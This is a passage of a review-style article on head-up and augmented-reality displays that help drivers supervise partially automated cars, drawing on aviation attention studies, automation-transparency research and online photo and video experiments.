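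The engineer John Lee also proposed showing operators the system's past performance. A manufacturer's fleet has far more failures than any one driver sees, so a display could warn that other cars often misread the next junction.

Much of the research on these displays has aims other than helping supervisors catch the automation's errors. In *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces Across Driver Roles and Vehicle Automation*, Vezzani, Strada and Bottino (2026) reviewed 117 publications and sorted the displays' purposes into safety, navigation, non-driving activities, takeover requests and building trust, with no separate category for catching errors. They also grouped Level 2 drivers with manual drivers, although a manual driver doesn't need to know what the car intends.

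### How much to show, and when

Colley, Rädler and their co-authors favour marking every object relevant to driving, in the side windows as well as the windshield, because a driver may take an unmarked object for an undetected one. On a crowded street, this could fill the view with dozens of tinted figures. Marking only the objects the car is responding to is tidier and may suit a supervisor better. If an unmarked pedestrian steps into the road, the driver should brake, whether the car has failed to detect the pedestrian or has classed them as irrelevant. But drivers would see unmarked people on the pavement all day and get used to them.

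Other displays show some information only when the car requests help. Stojmenova Pečečnik and Sodnik, in *Increasing Driver's Situational Awareness in Semi-automated Vehicles Using a Head-up Display*, developed one for Level 3 vehicles. They began with four prototypes, each with either fixed or aligned graphics and either a small or large amount of information. The final version combines features of all four.

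| Shown throughout the drive | Shown at a takeover request |
|---|---|
| Speed, speed limit and speeding warning | Speed and speed limit |
| Automation level and available or active assistance | Automation level and active assistance |
| Important road signs, from 150 metres before them | Boxes around road users who may affect safety |
| Directions drawn on the lane | A countdown from 15 seconds |
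| A warning if the vehicle ahead is too close | A 4,000 Hz tone, 5 seconds before the handover |
| Short messages | |

The boxes appear only when a driver who has been looking elsewhere needs to find the hazards quickly, so they don't get in the way at other times. This timing is wrong for a Level 2 supervisor, because the boxes never appear if the automation fails without warning.

The choice of where to display information involves similar trade-offs. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) notes that a screen below the windshield leaves the view of the road clear but can absorb the driver's attention. A fixed symbol on the windshield can also distract from the pedestrian it refers to, according to Vezzani and colleagues, while a box drawn around the pedestrian may partly hide them. A virtual shadow on the ground doesn't cover the pedestrian, and Vezzani and colleagues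 cite an experiment in which people interpreted pedestrians' movements better with shadows than with boxes.

Sound and vibration can reach a driver who is looking out of the side window, but they carry little detail. A beep cannot easily convey that the car has detected a cyclist but missed the child behind him. Designers have also tried strips of light around the cabin that glow in the direction of a hazard. These distract less than graphics on the glass, but if two pedestrians are in the same direction, the driver sees one glow whether the car has detected one or both.

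People read colour quickly if they can tell the colours apart. The danger scale in *Building Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* runs from green to red, which about one man in twelve has trouble distinguishing. Colley, Speidel and their co-authors list hue, shape and transparency as separate choices, and combining two would help these drivers.

### Fitting the display to the driver

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* recommends explaining more when a task is unfamiliar or uncertain, and less when people can work out the system's intent from what it is doing. A new owner might see forecasts and reasons that an experienced one does not. But experienced owners are also the most likely to have become complacent, so showing them less as they gain experience would remove information just as they start to check less.

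In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used software to search for each person's best display. The display had 16 settings: seven turned elements on or off, five controlled transparency and four controlled size. The on/off settings alone allow 128 combinations. Participants watched a simulated drive and rated the display, and the software used their ratings to choose the next version, for up to 20 rounds on the first day. Some of the 74 participants kept refining their displays for two more days, and their ratings improved.

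The program searched for settings that raised trust, perceived safety, predictability, acceptance and visual appeal, and lowered mental effort. It would have stopped early for any participant who gave the best possible score on every measure. These goals are reasonable for passengers in a Level 4 car, the role participants were asked to imagine. For a supervisor, the same search could be harmful because the scoring doesn't reward a display for revealing a mistake. If hiding uncertain forecasts made people feel safer, the program would tend to hide them.

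### Approving a manoeuvre or correcting a prediction

Some cars need the driver's approval before carrying out a plan. On suitable highways, BMW's new iX3 can suggest a lane change when it comes up behind slower traffic, and the driver accepts by glancing into the mirror on that side. The car then signals and moves over when its system assesses the move as safe, according to BMW's announcement of the model, *The All-New BMW iX3* (Hanson, 2025). This design is useful because the glance that gives consent is also the first step in checking the lane, though it cannot ensure that the driver takes in what the mirror shows.

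Approval protects only against actions that the car proposes, so it doesn't help when the car misses a red light and proposes nothing. Tesla's older traffic-light feature has the same limit when it fails to detect a light.

A display can go further and let the driver correct the car's predictions by supplying information it lacks. In *Hybrid Eyes*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2022) built a simulator prototype around driving software from the Honda Research Institute. The software predicts lane changes from the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby vehicles. It may predict that a slow truck in the right-hand lane will carry straight on, even though the driver can see that the lane is about to end. To correct it, the driver looks at the truck and double-taps the steering wheel. An eye tracker identifies the truck, which turns red on the screen, and a sound confirms the selection. The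 software then treats the truck as about to move left, and may slow the car to open a gap.

An earlier version used speech to confirm the choice, which was too slow when the vehicles were approaching each other quickly. The newer screen also puts a red arrow beside any vehicle that the software predicts will change lanes. The arrow is essential because a driver who can't see the car's prediction doesn't know whether it needs correcting.

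The prototype selects the vehicle closest to the driver's line of sight, provided it is within 30 degrees of that line. At 50 metres, a vehicle could be 29 metres to the side and still be selected. If a real car failed to detect the truck, the system could not select it and might select the car beside it instead. The driver would have to look down at the screen to notice the mistake.

Wang and colleagues place this design between others that let people help with perception, planning or the car's movement. For perception, they describe ORIAS, in which the car prompts the driver to name an object it cannot classify. The driver has little time to answer at speed, and the car must first detect that it needs help. When a collision is a second or two away, pressing the brake is a better correction than any of these designs offers.

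### Making the graphics line up with the road

Unlike a fixed icon, a box around one pedestrian in a group can show which of them the car has detected. To place the box accurately, the system has to track the driver's eyes, model the surroundings in three dimensions and correct for the curve of the windshield. The table compares the one-degree error in the car's direction with other small errors, assuming that the driver's eyes are 1.2 metres above a flat road.

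| Error | What the driver sees |
|---|---|
| The car's direction is wrong by 1 degree | A marker for a pedestrian 50 m away is 0.9 m to one side |
| The car's nose dips by 0.5 degrees without correction | A path that should end 50 m away seems to end at 37 m |
| The nose rises by 0.5 degrees without correction | The same path seems to end at 79 m |
| The driver's head is 5 cm from its assumed position, with the image 10 m away | A marker at 50 m is 0.2 m to one side |
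| The same, with the image 2.5 m away | The marker is almost 1 m to one side |
| A 100 ms delay at 50 km/h on a straight road | A stop line on the road appears 1.4 m beyond the real one |
| A 100 ms delay while turning at 20 degrees a second | A marker for a pedestrian 20 m away is 0.7 m to one side |

Small vertical errors are the most harmful in a planned-path display. The driver looks along the road at a shallow angle, so half a degree covers many metres of it. When the car goes over a bump, a path that should end at the stop line can appear to run through the junction, and a driver who trusted it might brake unnecessarily. A clear bar across the end of the path, or the words "stopping at line", would be a more reliable sign that the car plans to stop than the path's apparent length.

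Delay matters more in turns than on straight roads, because in a turn the whole scene swings across the windshield and the graphics trail behind it. On a straight road, the direction of a pedestrian far ahead hardly changes in 100 milliseconds. Software can compensate by predicting where the car will be when the image appears. This works for steady motion but less well for a pothole or a sudden swerve.

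Even a perfectly aligned graphic can look wrong because the display's image has a fixed optical distance. The eyes may focus at 10 metres while they point at a pedestrian 50 metres away. Vezzani and colleagues warn that this conflict can strain the eyes and impair depth perception.

Field of view limits these displays more than their advertised sizes suggest. Vezzani and colleagues report that it rarely exceeds 20 degrees in current displays. In *XPENG launches AI-enabled AR-HUD co-developed with Huawei*, Monika reports that the Chinese carmaker XPeng and the technology company Huawei advertise an 87-inch image at a distance of 10 metres. The diagonal is therefore 2.2 metres, which means the image spans less than 13 degrees even from corner to corner.

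For a car with such a display, a pedestrian standing 4 metres to one side leaves the image when the car is 36 metres away. At 50 km/h, that is almost exactly where a driver must start responding to stop in time. The box around the pedestrian then disappears, and the driver cannot tell whether the car has lost the person or is still tracking them outside the image. A small arrow at the edge of the image could show that the car is still tracking them. Traffic lights are harder to mark because head-up displays usually sit low in the driver's view, and a light mounted 5 metres up is 11 degrees above eye level at 20 metres. An icon is often the only practical way to show how the car has interpreted the light.

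Brightness is the remaining obstacle, because a head-up display can add light to the scene but cannot darken what lies behind it. XPeng and Huawei give the brightness of their display as 12,000 nits (a unit of brightness). Sunlit asphalt is roughly 3,000 nits, so a graphic shown against it would be about five times as bright as its surroundings. Against snow or a bright cloud of 30,000 nits, the graphic would be only 1.4 times as bright. At night the display has to dim sharply, or its glare will hide the people it is meant to mark.

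### What cars on sale show

Fully aligned AR displays remain rare in mass-produced cars, according to Vezzani and colleagues. Volkswagen's ID.3 and ID.4 highlight the lane and the vehicle ahead, and the Mercedes-Benz S-Class overlays chevrons on the road to show a turn. Neither company has published enough for the reviewers to judge how the graphics follow the real scene.

Chevrons for a turn show the navigation route, which is different from the car's plan. The route stays the same whether or not the car has noticed a cyclist in the junction. A driver who mistakes a glowing route line on the road for the car's planned path will wrongly take it as evidence that the car has noticed what is ahead.

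BMW's iX3 has a band of information across the bottom of the windshield and, above it, an optional 3D head-up display. Hanson describes "integrated navigation and automated driving graphics" in the driver's view. It is unclear from this description whether the car draws its planned path or whether the graphics follow objects on the road.

XPeng claims more for the display it launched with Huawei in June 2025, first in its G7 model. TechNode's *Xpeng partners with Huawei for what it calls the world's best head-up* (2025) reports that the display marks lanes in heavy rain and includes cues about the assisted driving system. 42HOW's *Will Xpeng and Huawei's AR-HUD Redefine Smart Driving?* (2025) lists six situations in which the driver can see what the car intends, including lane changes, the choice of an overtaking path, and automatic stopping and starting at traffic lights. Monika adds parking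 manoeuvres and a safe path through narrow roads.

Of these production displays, XPeng's comes closest to answering the supervisor's question at a red light. XPeng says it aims to increase confidence in the driving system, and the figures it has promoted describe the image: a delay of 100 milliseconds, distortion below 1%, and the brightness and size already mentioned. A supervisor would also need to know how many seconds before braking the stopping cue appears, and how often the car fails to do what the cue shows.

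Tesla shows the car's path and surroundings on a screen inside the car instead of on the windshield. Waymo's robotaxis also show riders the nearby traffic and the route on cabin screens. Waymo's display only needs to reassure riders, because they are not responsible for catching the car's mistakes. A Tesla driver sees a similar picture but is still responsible for anything it omits.

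## Evidence from aircraft, other automated systems and human-driven cars

Aircraft had head-up displays long before cars did, so much of the research on how these displays affect attention was done with pilots. Those pilots were mostly flying by hand, and the drivers in comparable road studies were steering. People who oversee drones, robots and power stations do work that is more like supervising an automated vehicle. Experiments with them test whether they do better when they can see what the automated system is doing and why.

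### Looking at the road without noticing what happens there

A driver reading a message on the windshield may miss a pedestrian stepping out behind it, even while facing the road, because people take in only part of what reaches their eyes. In a 1975 experiment by Neisser and Becklen, people watched two video games superimposed on one screen. While they followed one game, they did very poorly at noticing events in the other, even obvious ones. Long (1994), in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, describes this experiment and a later one in which people improved with practice.

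Psychologists explain such failures in two ways. In one theory, attention works like a spotlight that covers part of the view, so anything very close to what a person is looking for interferes. In the other, people first group parts of a scene into objects by shared outline, colour and movement, then attend to one object at a time. Most head-up graphics share a colour and stay still on the glass while the road moves, so people easily see them as a separate object. They may instead see a graphic that moves with the road as part of the thing it marks.

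A display can cost a driver attention in three ways, and each needs a different test.

| Cost | What happens | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Graphics cover things outside or give the eyes more to search through | Add graphics and time how quickly people spot events outside |
| Attentional tunnelling | Attention stays on the graphics while something visible happens behind them | Stage a surprise outside, with the same graphics either in the forward view or lower down |
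| High workload | The task leaves too little mental capacity, wherever the graphics are | Questionnaires, a second task, eye and body measures |

Clutter slows people down even when they know what to look for, while attentional tunnelling mostly affects whether they notice things they don't expect. A low workload score doesn't rule out either problem, because a driver absorbed in an easy, attractive display may feel no strain. Measuring performance on a second task doesn't distinguish these problems either, because any of them can slow the driver.

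A display can interfere with attention even when it adds almost no clutter. In *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001) asked 32 young men to fly a simulated aircraft along a winding line of markers on the ground while keeping to a height of 100 feet. Three digits showing their height appeared over the path, about 8 or 15 degrees away from it, or not at all. The digits helped participants hold their height in every position, but participants followed the path less accurately when the digits were on top of it than when they were elsewhere. Refocusing the eyes cannot explain the difference, because everything was on one monitor at one distance.

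Surprisingly, people used both sources better when they had to move their eyes between them. Foyle and colleagues suggest that the eye movement makes people aware of which source they are attending to. Stokes and Wickens, cited by Long, had made a similar argument about pilots. A pilot looking down at the instruments knows that the outside view has gone and makes a habit of looking up, but nothing prompts a pilot using a head-up display to check.

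A carmaker could apply this finding to a speed reading or a status icon by placing it at least 8 degrees from the part of the road that matters, which is 2.8 metres to the side at a distance of 20 metres. It can't move a detection box this way, because the box has to appear over the pedestrian.

### The aircraft on the runway

The best-known evidence of tunnelling comes from *Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980). Eight airline pilots landed a simulated Boeing 727 in poor visibility, turbulence and shifting winds. Each flew 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. When another aircraft unexpectedly blocked the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds without it. Two pilots using the head-up display never saw the other aircraft. Yet the pilots flew more accurately with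 the display in all conditions.

A car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in 2.4 seconds, the difference between the two averages. But according to Long, only six trials were usable, four with the head-up display and two without, because an experimenter pointed out the obstacle to two of the pilots. The comparison was also uneven because the head-up display gave the most accurate guidance late in the approach, so pilots using conventional instruments had more reason to look outside early.

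The same pilots readily abandoned the display when it was plainly wrong. In some approaches, faulty guidance led them to one side of the runway. Once the runway came into view, seven of the eight reported switching to the view outside and correcting their course. A driver might likewise dismiss a planned path that runs into a wall, but a pedestrian missing from the display does not create such an obvious conflict with the view outside.

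Long designed a fairer test, which he and his adviser, Christopher Wickens, published in a journal in 1995. Thirty-two pilots flew simulated approaches with the same graphics either in the forward view or 13 degrees lower, always at the same optical distance. For half the pilots, the graphics included a runway outline that lay over the real runway when shown head-up. The other half saw conventional needles instead. On the last of 36 approaches, an airliner taxied onto the runway.

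Long left seven pilots out of the analysis: one had expected the airliner, and six had seen it but waited to find out whether it would take off. The others responded more slowly when the graphics were shown head-up, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.04). The experiment supports the earlier finding with better controls, although each pilot could be surprised only once.

Its evidence on aligned graphics is weaker. The delay seemed smaller for pilots with the runway outline, but each combination of graphics and position had only about six pilots, and the difference could easily have been due to chance (p < 0.27). The outline clearly helped with flying. Once the aircraft came out of the clouds, pilots with the outline flew more accurately head-up than head-down, while those with needles did about equally well in both positions. All 16 pilots who had the outline preferred it head-up.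 That preference made sense for routine approaches, but it did not reflect the delay in responding to the airliner.

In a 1991 study by Larish and Wickens, also described by Long, a head-up display helped pilots respond to an expected warning but slowed their response to an unexpected wind alert and to an aircraft on the runway. In a more realistic follow-up, pilots took an average of 22.5 seconds to respond to the runway obstacle with the head-up display and 16.3 seconds with the head-down display, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The long times suggest that pilots were unsure what they were seeing.

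A test in real aircraft suggested the opposite. The company that ran it told Long that pilots with a head-up display noticed obstacles on the runway sooner than the pilots beside them who had none. The company kept the details private, so it is hard to know how much weight the result deserves. Long offers a plausible reason for the difference. In a simulator, the graphics and the scene are both computer images, which people may find harder to tell apart than glowing lines and a solid aircraft.

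Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, combined all the studies they could find that compared equivalent information shown head-up and head-down. Pilots did better head-up on most tasks. They did worse at keeping on course in cruise flight and at noticing events on the final approach, the latter only when the events were entirely unexpected. Graphics aligned with the outside scene also worked better than unaligned ones. These combined results are much stronger evidence of tunnelling than the famous 1980 experiment, and they also show that the problem is narrow.

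When pilots know what to look for, a head-up display can help them find it. In the second experiment in Wickens and Ververs (1998), *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays*, 24 pilots watched for helicopters that appeared repeatedly behind the graphics during cruise flight. They spotted the helicopters 0.66 seconds sooner with a head-up display than with a head-down one, probably because they moved their eyes less and did not have to refocus. A car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in that time.

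Wickens and Ververs also tested the effect of clutter by adding plausible but unnecessary data to the display. Pilots then took longer to notice both the helicopters and changes in their own instructions. Dimming the extra data removed any clear delay in spotting the helicopters, but some delay remained in noticing the instruction changes. A car display could likewise dim the boxes around parked cars and people well away from the road. The driver could still check what the car had detected, with less interference in spotting everything else.

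### Graphics that direct attention

A detection box also shows the driver where to look. In Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, 56 people searched a room for a target among 48 objects, either unaided or with sometimes incorrect cues from an AR headset. As the title indicates, the cues made the search fast and accurate, but people sometimes found them too compelling.

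Detection displays have a further problem even when every box is correct, because they mark what the car has found and the supervisor's job is to catch what it has missed. The boxes can help or harm, depending on how the driver uses them. Suppose 12 people and vehicles are near a junction, the car has missed one, and the driver has time to check three. A driver who chooses at random has a one-in-four chance of checking the one the car missed. If the boxes attract all three glances, the chance falls to zero. If the driver has learned to look for things without boxes, and the display shows nearly everything the car has detected, the chance could be close to 100%.

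Rong, Wu and Sun, in *The Evaluation of AR-HUD Visual Augmentation Method Based on Situation Awareness*, compared boxes, arrows and shadows using eye movements and the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, a questionnaire on which people rate their own awareness. Boxes did best overall. In an experiment cited by Vezzani and colleagues, however, shadows helped people interpret pedestrians' movements better than boxes did. Both results may hold, because a box may make a person easier to find while a shadow makes it clearer where they stand and which way they are going. To choose between them for a supervisor, researchers would also need to measure how often drivers notice a pedestrian with no marking, which studies of marking styles do not usually test.

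Evidence that a head-up display can delay drivers goes back at least to 1995. Wickens and Ververs report that Ward, Parkes and Lindsay found that year that drivers with a head-up display responded significantly more slowly when the car ahead stopped abruptly. The result matters because a braking car is an ordinary hazard and is directly in front of the driver. *Head-up displays and their automotive application*, an overview by Ward and Parkes drawn mostly from aviation, lists complex backgrounds, unfamiliarity with the display and differences in how people perceive things among the main concerns for cars. The background behind the graphics is far more complex on a city street than on an empty runway.

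Warnings are a more promising use, since they appear only when the driver needs to act. But according to *Are Warnings Suitable for Presentation in Head-Up Display?* (Niu, Gao and Shi, 2024), their effectiveness is still controversial because researchers have used different driving measures, kinds of warning and traffic situations.

The most encouraging evidence from human-driven cars concerns navigation. In *Interaction Design of Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology done with Volvo Cars, Allander and Hassan (2026) tested 20 people on real roads. Each drove one route with an AR head-up display and another without. The graphics guided them through turns, lane changes, motorway exits and roundabouts. With the display, participants looked less at the centre screen and rated their workload lower, especially mental demand, effort and frustration.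 They also found the directions easier to follow, although some were confused at first.

Less time looking at the centre screen is a benefit, because a driver looking down at a map can't see the road. But an eye tracker can't show whether the driver was attending to the traffic or to the AR arrow, because it measures only where the eyes point, and the arrow lies in the same direction as the road. The comparison also favours the AR display because drivers need directions anyway, so moving them onto the windshield replaces a glance down. Detection boxes would not have this advantage, because they give a driver who has been supervising without them something additional to look at.

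Allander and Hassan measured situation awareness with a questionnaire based on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Self-ratings are quick to collect, but people can't report a hazard they never noticed. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) avoids this problem by pausing a simulation and asking people about the scene, which is hardly possible in traffic. In one experiment with a crewed helicopter and drones, operators who had more information about the automation did better on SAGAT but not on SART.

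### Showing operators what the automation is doing

That experiment is one of 17 in a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. All 17 compared displays that gave less information about an automated system with displays that gave more, such as its goals, its reasons and what it expected to happen. About half used the agent transparency model that designers also apply to cars. The results depended on the operator's job.

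| Operator's job | Experiments | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting proposals | 6 | Usually more accurate, with mixed effects on speed | Measured in only one | No change |
| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Often better | Unchanged or better | Usually lower or unchanged |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Hardly measured | Mixed | Mixed |

The reviewers did not calculate an average effect, because some experiments reported few or no statistics. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and 12 of the experiments tested people who were not experts in the job, often students. The results are still encouraging, because extra information usually did not overload people and often helped those who had a use for it.

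The most relevant results concern automation that makes mistakes. If a system's proposals are right 80% of the time, an operator who accepts all of them is also right 80% of the time but catches none of the errors, so researchers need to count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. Of the experiments that tested this, several found that operators with more information accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones, and none found that accuracy fell. This is the pattern expected from calibrated trust, and it is good evidence against the idea that showing people more about a system simply makes them trust it more.

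In one study, however, airline pilots reviewing an automated planner's suggestions for alternative landing sites verified the plans less when the system explained more. The explanations may have already answered their questions, or the pilots may have become complacent, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of checks alone.

Researchers have pooled the experiments statistically without getting a clear estimate of how much transparency helps. Later researchers cite Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, among the evidence that people use transparent automation more accurately, without slower decisions or higher perceived workload. But Rajabiyazdi, whose University of Toronto thesis examined the same question, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.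 The studies cover such different tasks and displays that an uncertain average is not surprising. It doesn't negate the benefits in particular jobs, but a carmaker can't assume its own display will help without testing it.

People also differ in how much they benefit. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), extra information helped people who scored higher on a measure of attention use the automation more accurately, but did not help those who scored lower. If this holds for drivers, a display could help attentive supervisors but not those most likely to miss an error.

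Telling people to check more carefully may not help. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. More information about the advice improved their accuracy, speed and perceived workload, and raised their trust. When their trust was inappropriate, some also received a message telling them to take their time and check the display, but this did not make them more accurate.

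The way designers present information matters as much as the amount. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in a full nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the automation's current activity beside the equipment it controlled, or announced its actions. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the licensed operators responded faster, detected more problems and found the work less demanding.

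In the third experiment, a single automated agent ran the plant's start-up while operators watched and stepped in when it was interrupted. Separate displays showed what the agent had done and was doing. This time the extra information did not clearly help, and operators detected fewer problems in the plant. The reviewers suggest that operators struggled to monitor the agent and the plant at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away.

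The third of these experiments is probably the closest to supervising an automated car, because one system does the whole job while a person watches both the system and the world it acts on. A detailed picture of the car's perception on a centre screen divides the driver's attention in the same way. The experiment is evidence against that arrangement, though power plant operators have far more instruments to watch than drivers do and usually more time.

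The nuclear results support putting information beside the thing it describes, but the aviation results show that graphics laid over a scene can hold people's attention. Designers can account for both findings by keeping aligned graphics few and simple, for example by showing a single bar where the car plans to stop.

### What applies to a supervisor who is not steering

The biggest benefit of head-up displays in aircraft was more accurate flying, because the graphics helped pilots control the aircraft. Supervisors of an automated car don't get this benefit, since the car steers itself. They gain only if the display helps them notice hazards or understand the car, and it may still distract them.

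That disadvantage was most consistent for events that people did not expect at all, and many silent failures are like this. The helicopter experiment may be a better guide for test operators who know that an unfinished system often makes mistakes and are actively looking for them. Graphics in the forward view may help these operators detect mistakes faster.

It is less clear whether people tunnel more or less when they are not steering. Pilots needed the graphics to fly, so they had a strong reason to keep looking at them. Wickens and Ververs report that tunnelling in the 1991 experiment appeared under particularly high workload. A supervisor on an empty motorway is under much less pressure and can ignore the display. But supervisors, unlike manual drivers, don't have to keep looking at the road to stay in their lane. With little else to do, they might watch an interesting animation for longer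 than a pilot would.

Drivers also vary more than pilots. *Head-Up Displays*, a conference paper on their use in cars, points out that most pilots must pass regular medical examinations that include eyesight, while drivers differ widely in age, vision, experience and training. Even within aviation, military pilots often have different tasks and workloads from civilian ones, as a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration cautions (Susindar, Ferris and colleagues, 2025, *Operational Human Factors Considerations for Head-Worn Display (HWD) Usage in Civil Aviation*). A display that suits a trained 30-year-old pilot may be too faint or too busy for a 75-year-old driver at dusk.

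The transparency experiments match a supervisor's responsibilities better, but their participants face a different kind of decision. An operator who receives a proposal knows there is something to judge, whereas the driver of a car that has missed a red light must first notice that a decision is needed. The review's only two experiments with self-driving cars did not test whether drivers notice this, because participants only watched and never had to intervene.

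Time is the other important difference. A delay half as long as the one in the 1980 runway experiment would use up the one second a driver has to decide at a red light at 50 km/h. A display that reveals the missed light early enough could make up for such a delay. But if the same display delays the driver's response to a child it has failed to mark, the driver gets no extra warning to make up for the lost time.

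## Photograph and video experiments

Those experiments studied pilots and plant operators rather than people watching a car drive itself. Researchers can test car displays cheaply by adding the graphics to a photograph or video of a street and asking people at home what they think of it. They don't need a working head-up display, and they can recruit hundreds of participants. However, most of these experiments measure opinions of the car and the display, and only a few test whether participants can use the display to catch a mistake.

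### Reading a planned path in a photograph

Swain, Kaye and Rakotonirainy (2023), in *Is my AV crashing?*, tested whether a planned-path display, which they call the shared intended pathway, could help drivers anticipate silent failures. A coloured strip on the road shows where the car is about to go. Red means it will brake, yellow that it will cruise, and green that it will accelerate or hold its speed. Yellow and green overlap, since a cruising car also holds its speed.

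The participants were 394 licensed drivers in Australia, aged 17 to 85, with an average age of 28. Each saw six photographs of traffic from the driver's seat. Every scene had one version with a safe path and another in which the path led to a crash, and both came with or without blue boxes around the road users, signs and lights that the car had recognised. Participants said whether a human needed to intervene, then rated their trust in the car and the usefulness of the display.

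Participants gave the right answer 87% of the time. Their trust averaged 5.46 out of 7 when the path was safe and 2.24 when it was unsafe. The boxes had no significant effect on accuracy, speed or trust.

The 87% mainly measures whether people could read the graphic. Before the test, the researchers explained that an unsafe path meant answering "yes" and a safe path "no". They showed an example of each, then two practice photographs that participants had to answer correctly before moving on. Since the same street appeared with a safe path and with an unsafe one, the path alone determined the right answer.

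Swain and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot show that the path improved anyone's judgement, because no participant saw a photograph without one. Adding such photographs would not have helped much. People would have had to guess, because a still picture without a path gives no clue to what the car will do next.

Mistakes about unsafe paths are more dangerous than mistakes about safe ones, and participants made more of them, but the article does not give the two rates separately. If about half the answers concerned unsafe paths, as the random allocation implies, people missed between 13% and 26% of the failures. The figure for the six test photographs alone could be slightly different, because the article reports 3,151 answers, or about eight per person, which may include answers to the two practice photographs.

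Participants also knew that failures would be common. Suppose they missed 20% of the unsafe paths and wrongly intervened at 6% of the safe ones, for an average of 87% correct. If a car on the road missed one red light in 10,000, a driver with the same error rates would brake needlessly about 600 times for every real failure. Drivers would probably learn to read the path better with practice, but they would also come to expect it to be safe.

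People took an average of 4.75 seconds to respond to an unsafe path and 5.96 seconds to a safe one. Even the faster response would use up all of the 4.7 seconds that a display can give a driver 100 metres from a red light at 50 km/h. The comparison is harsh, though, because participants had to take in a new scene and click a button, whereas a driver who has been watching the road already knows most of what is there. Swain and colleagues were testing whether people could interpret the path, and did not treat the times as braking times.

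### Why the boxes made no difference

The boxes could not have helped participants find the failures, because they marked the same road users in the safe and unsafe versions of each scene. In every unsafe photograph with boxes, the car had recognised the person or vehicle it was about to hit. The experiment therefore did not test the main use of a detection display, which is to reveal what the car has missed. Swain and colleagues suggest testing this by leaving a few important road users without boxes.

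The boxes might have made a dangerous path look safer. Average trust was almost the same with them (3.87) as without them (3.84), which is mildly reassuring. But these averages combine safe and unsafe scenes, so they could hide a small rise in trust in the unsafe ones.

The large difference in trust between safe and unsafe paths is partly due to the questions. Right after seeing a path that led to a crash, participants rated statements such as "I trust the vehicle to avoid an unsafe manoeuvre ahead", and anyone who had understood the picture would have had little reason to agree. The displayed path was also always correct. Nobody saw a path that ended safely at the stop line when the car was going to drive on, so the experiment cannot show whether people would doubt the car when the display was wrong.

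### The same display in video

A companion experiment, *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024), did include clips without a display. Participants watched six 10- to 15-second videos of automated driving with either no graphics, the path alone, or the path and boxes. After each video, they answered questions about trust, situation awareness, stress and whether they would want to use such a car.

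With the path, participants reported less stress, found the display more useful and were more willing to use automated vehicles in future. The boxes also raised ratings of usefulness and willingness to use the cars. But in the photographs, the average usefulness rating had been 4.79 out of 7 both with and without boxes. Boxes that follow moving people may seem more helpful than boxes in a still picture.

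This is better evidence that people like the path, because they could compare it with having no path. The researchers also asked about trust and situation awareness, but the abstract lists neither as a benefit. Lower stress is also not always good for a supervisor. A driver whose car is about to run a red light should feel stressed, so a useful display would lower stress in safe clips and raise it in dangerous ones.

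The two experiments are probably not independent. Both report 394 participants with an average age of 28.24, and Swain and colleagues describe theirs as part of a larger online study. If the same people took part in both, the shared finding that the path is useful is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate groups.

### Which graphics raise workload

Designers also need to know which graphics are useful enough to justify the attention they take. Two studies from Ulm University compared graphics in videos of city driving. In the 2022 study, Colley and colleagues showed 216 Americans, with an average age of 26, the same drive through Ulm. Each of eight groups, with about 27 people per group, saw a different combination of detections, predictions and the planned path. One of these groups saw no graphics.

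The predictions raised workload. People who saw them rated mental demand at 12.4 out of 20, compared with 9.9 for those who did not. They also rated clutter higher, at 4.2 out of 7 compared with 2.5. Neither the detections nor the planned path had a clear effect on workload.

The predictions included coloured circles above pedestrians and cyclists as well as arrows in front of vehicles, so the experiment cannot show which was more tiring. Colley and colleagues think people may have been comparing the software's guesses about pedestrians, some of them wrong, with their own. A supervisor ought to make that comparison, so some of the added effort could be worthwhile. The researchers did not test whether this effort helped anyone notice a wrong prediction.

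The predictions also lowered participants' opinion of the car. They rated its recognition of pedestrians 4.51 out of 7 with the predictions, compared with 5.65 without them. Its steering was also rated slightly lower with the predictions, although everyone had watched the same drive. Showing the planned path reduced trust from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5.

Colley and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people trust automated cars too much until they see how the software works. The detections and pedestrian predictions came from real software, with its flicker and mistakes, so lower ratings could reflect a more realistic view. But people may also have rated the car lower because they disliked the cluttered picture. The researchers could not separate these explanations without knowing how well the car drove itself, and the study used no self-driving car. They had filmed the street on a phone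 from the passenger seat and added the graphics later.

The researchers drew the planned path by hand, so the lower trust in it is especially hard to explain as participants discovering the software's limits. The researchers still recommend offering all three kinds of graphics and letting users switch each one off. Their results support a more cautious default for a busy street, with the predictions off until the driver asks for them.

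The second study, published in 2023, gave a different result for the planned path. Colley and colleagues first showed 280 people a two-minute simulated drive, either plain or with one of 12 designs for showing uncertain paths. No design clearly beat the others or the plain video, and workload was low throughout, between 3 and 4 out of 20. This weakens their conclusion that colour conveys uncertainty best. They chose a coloured line partly because earlier researchers had favoured colour and partly because fading the line made it harder to understand.

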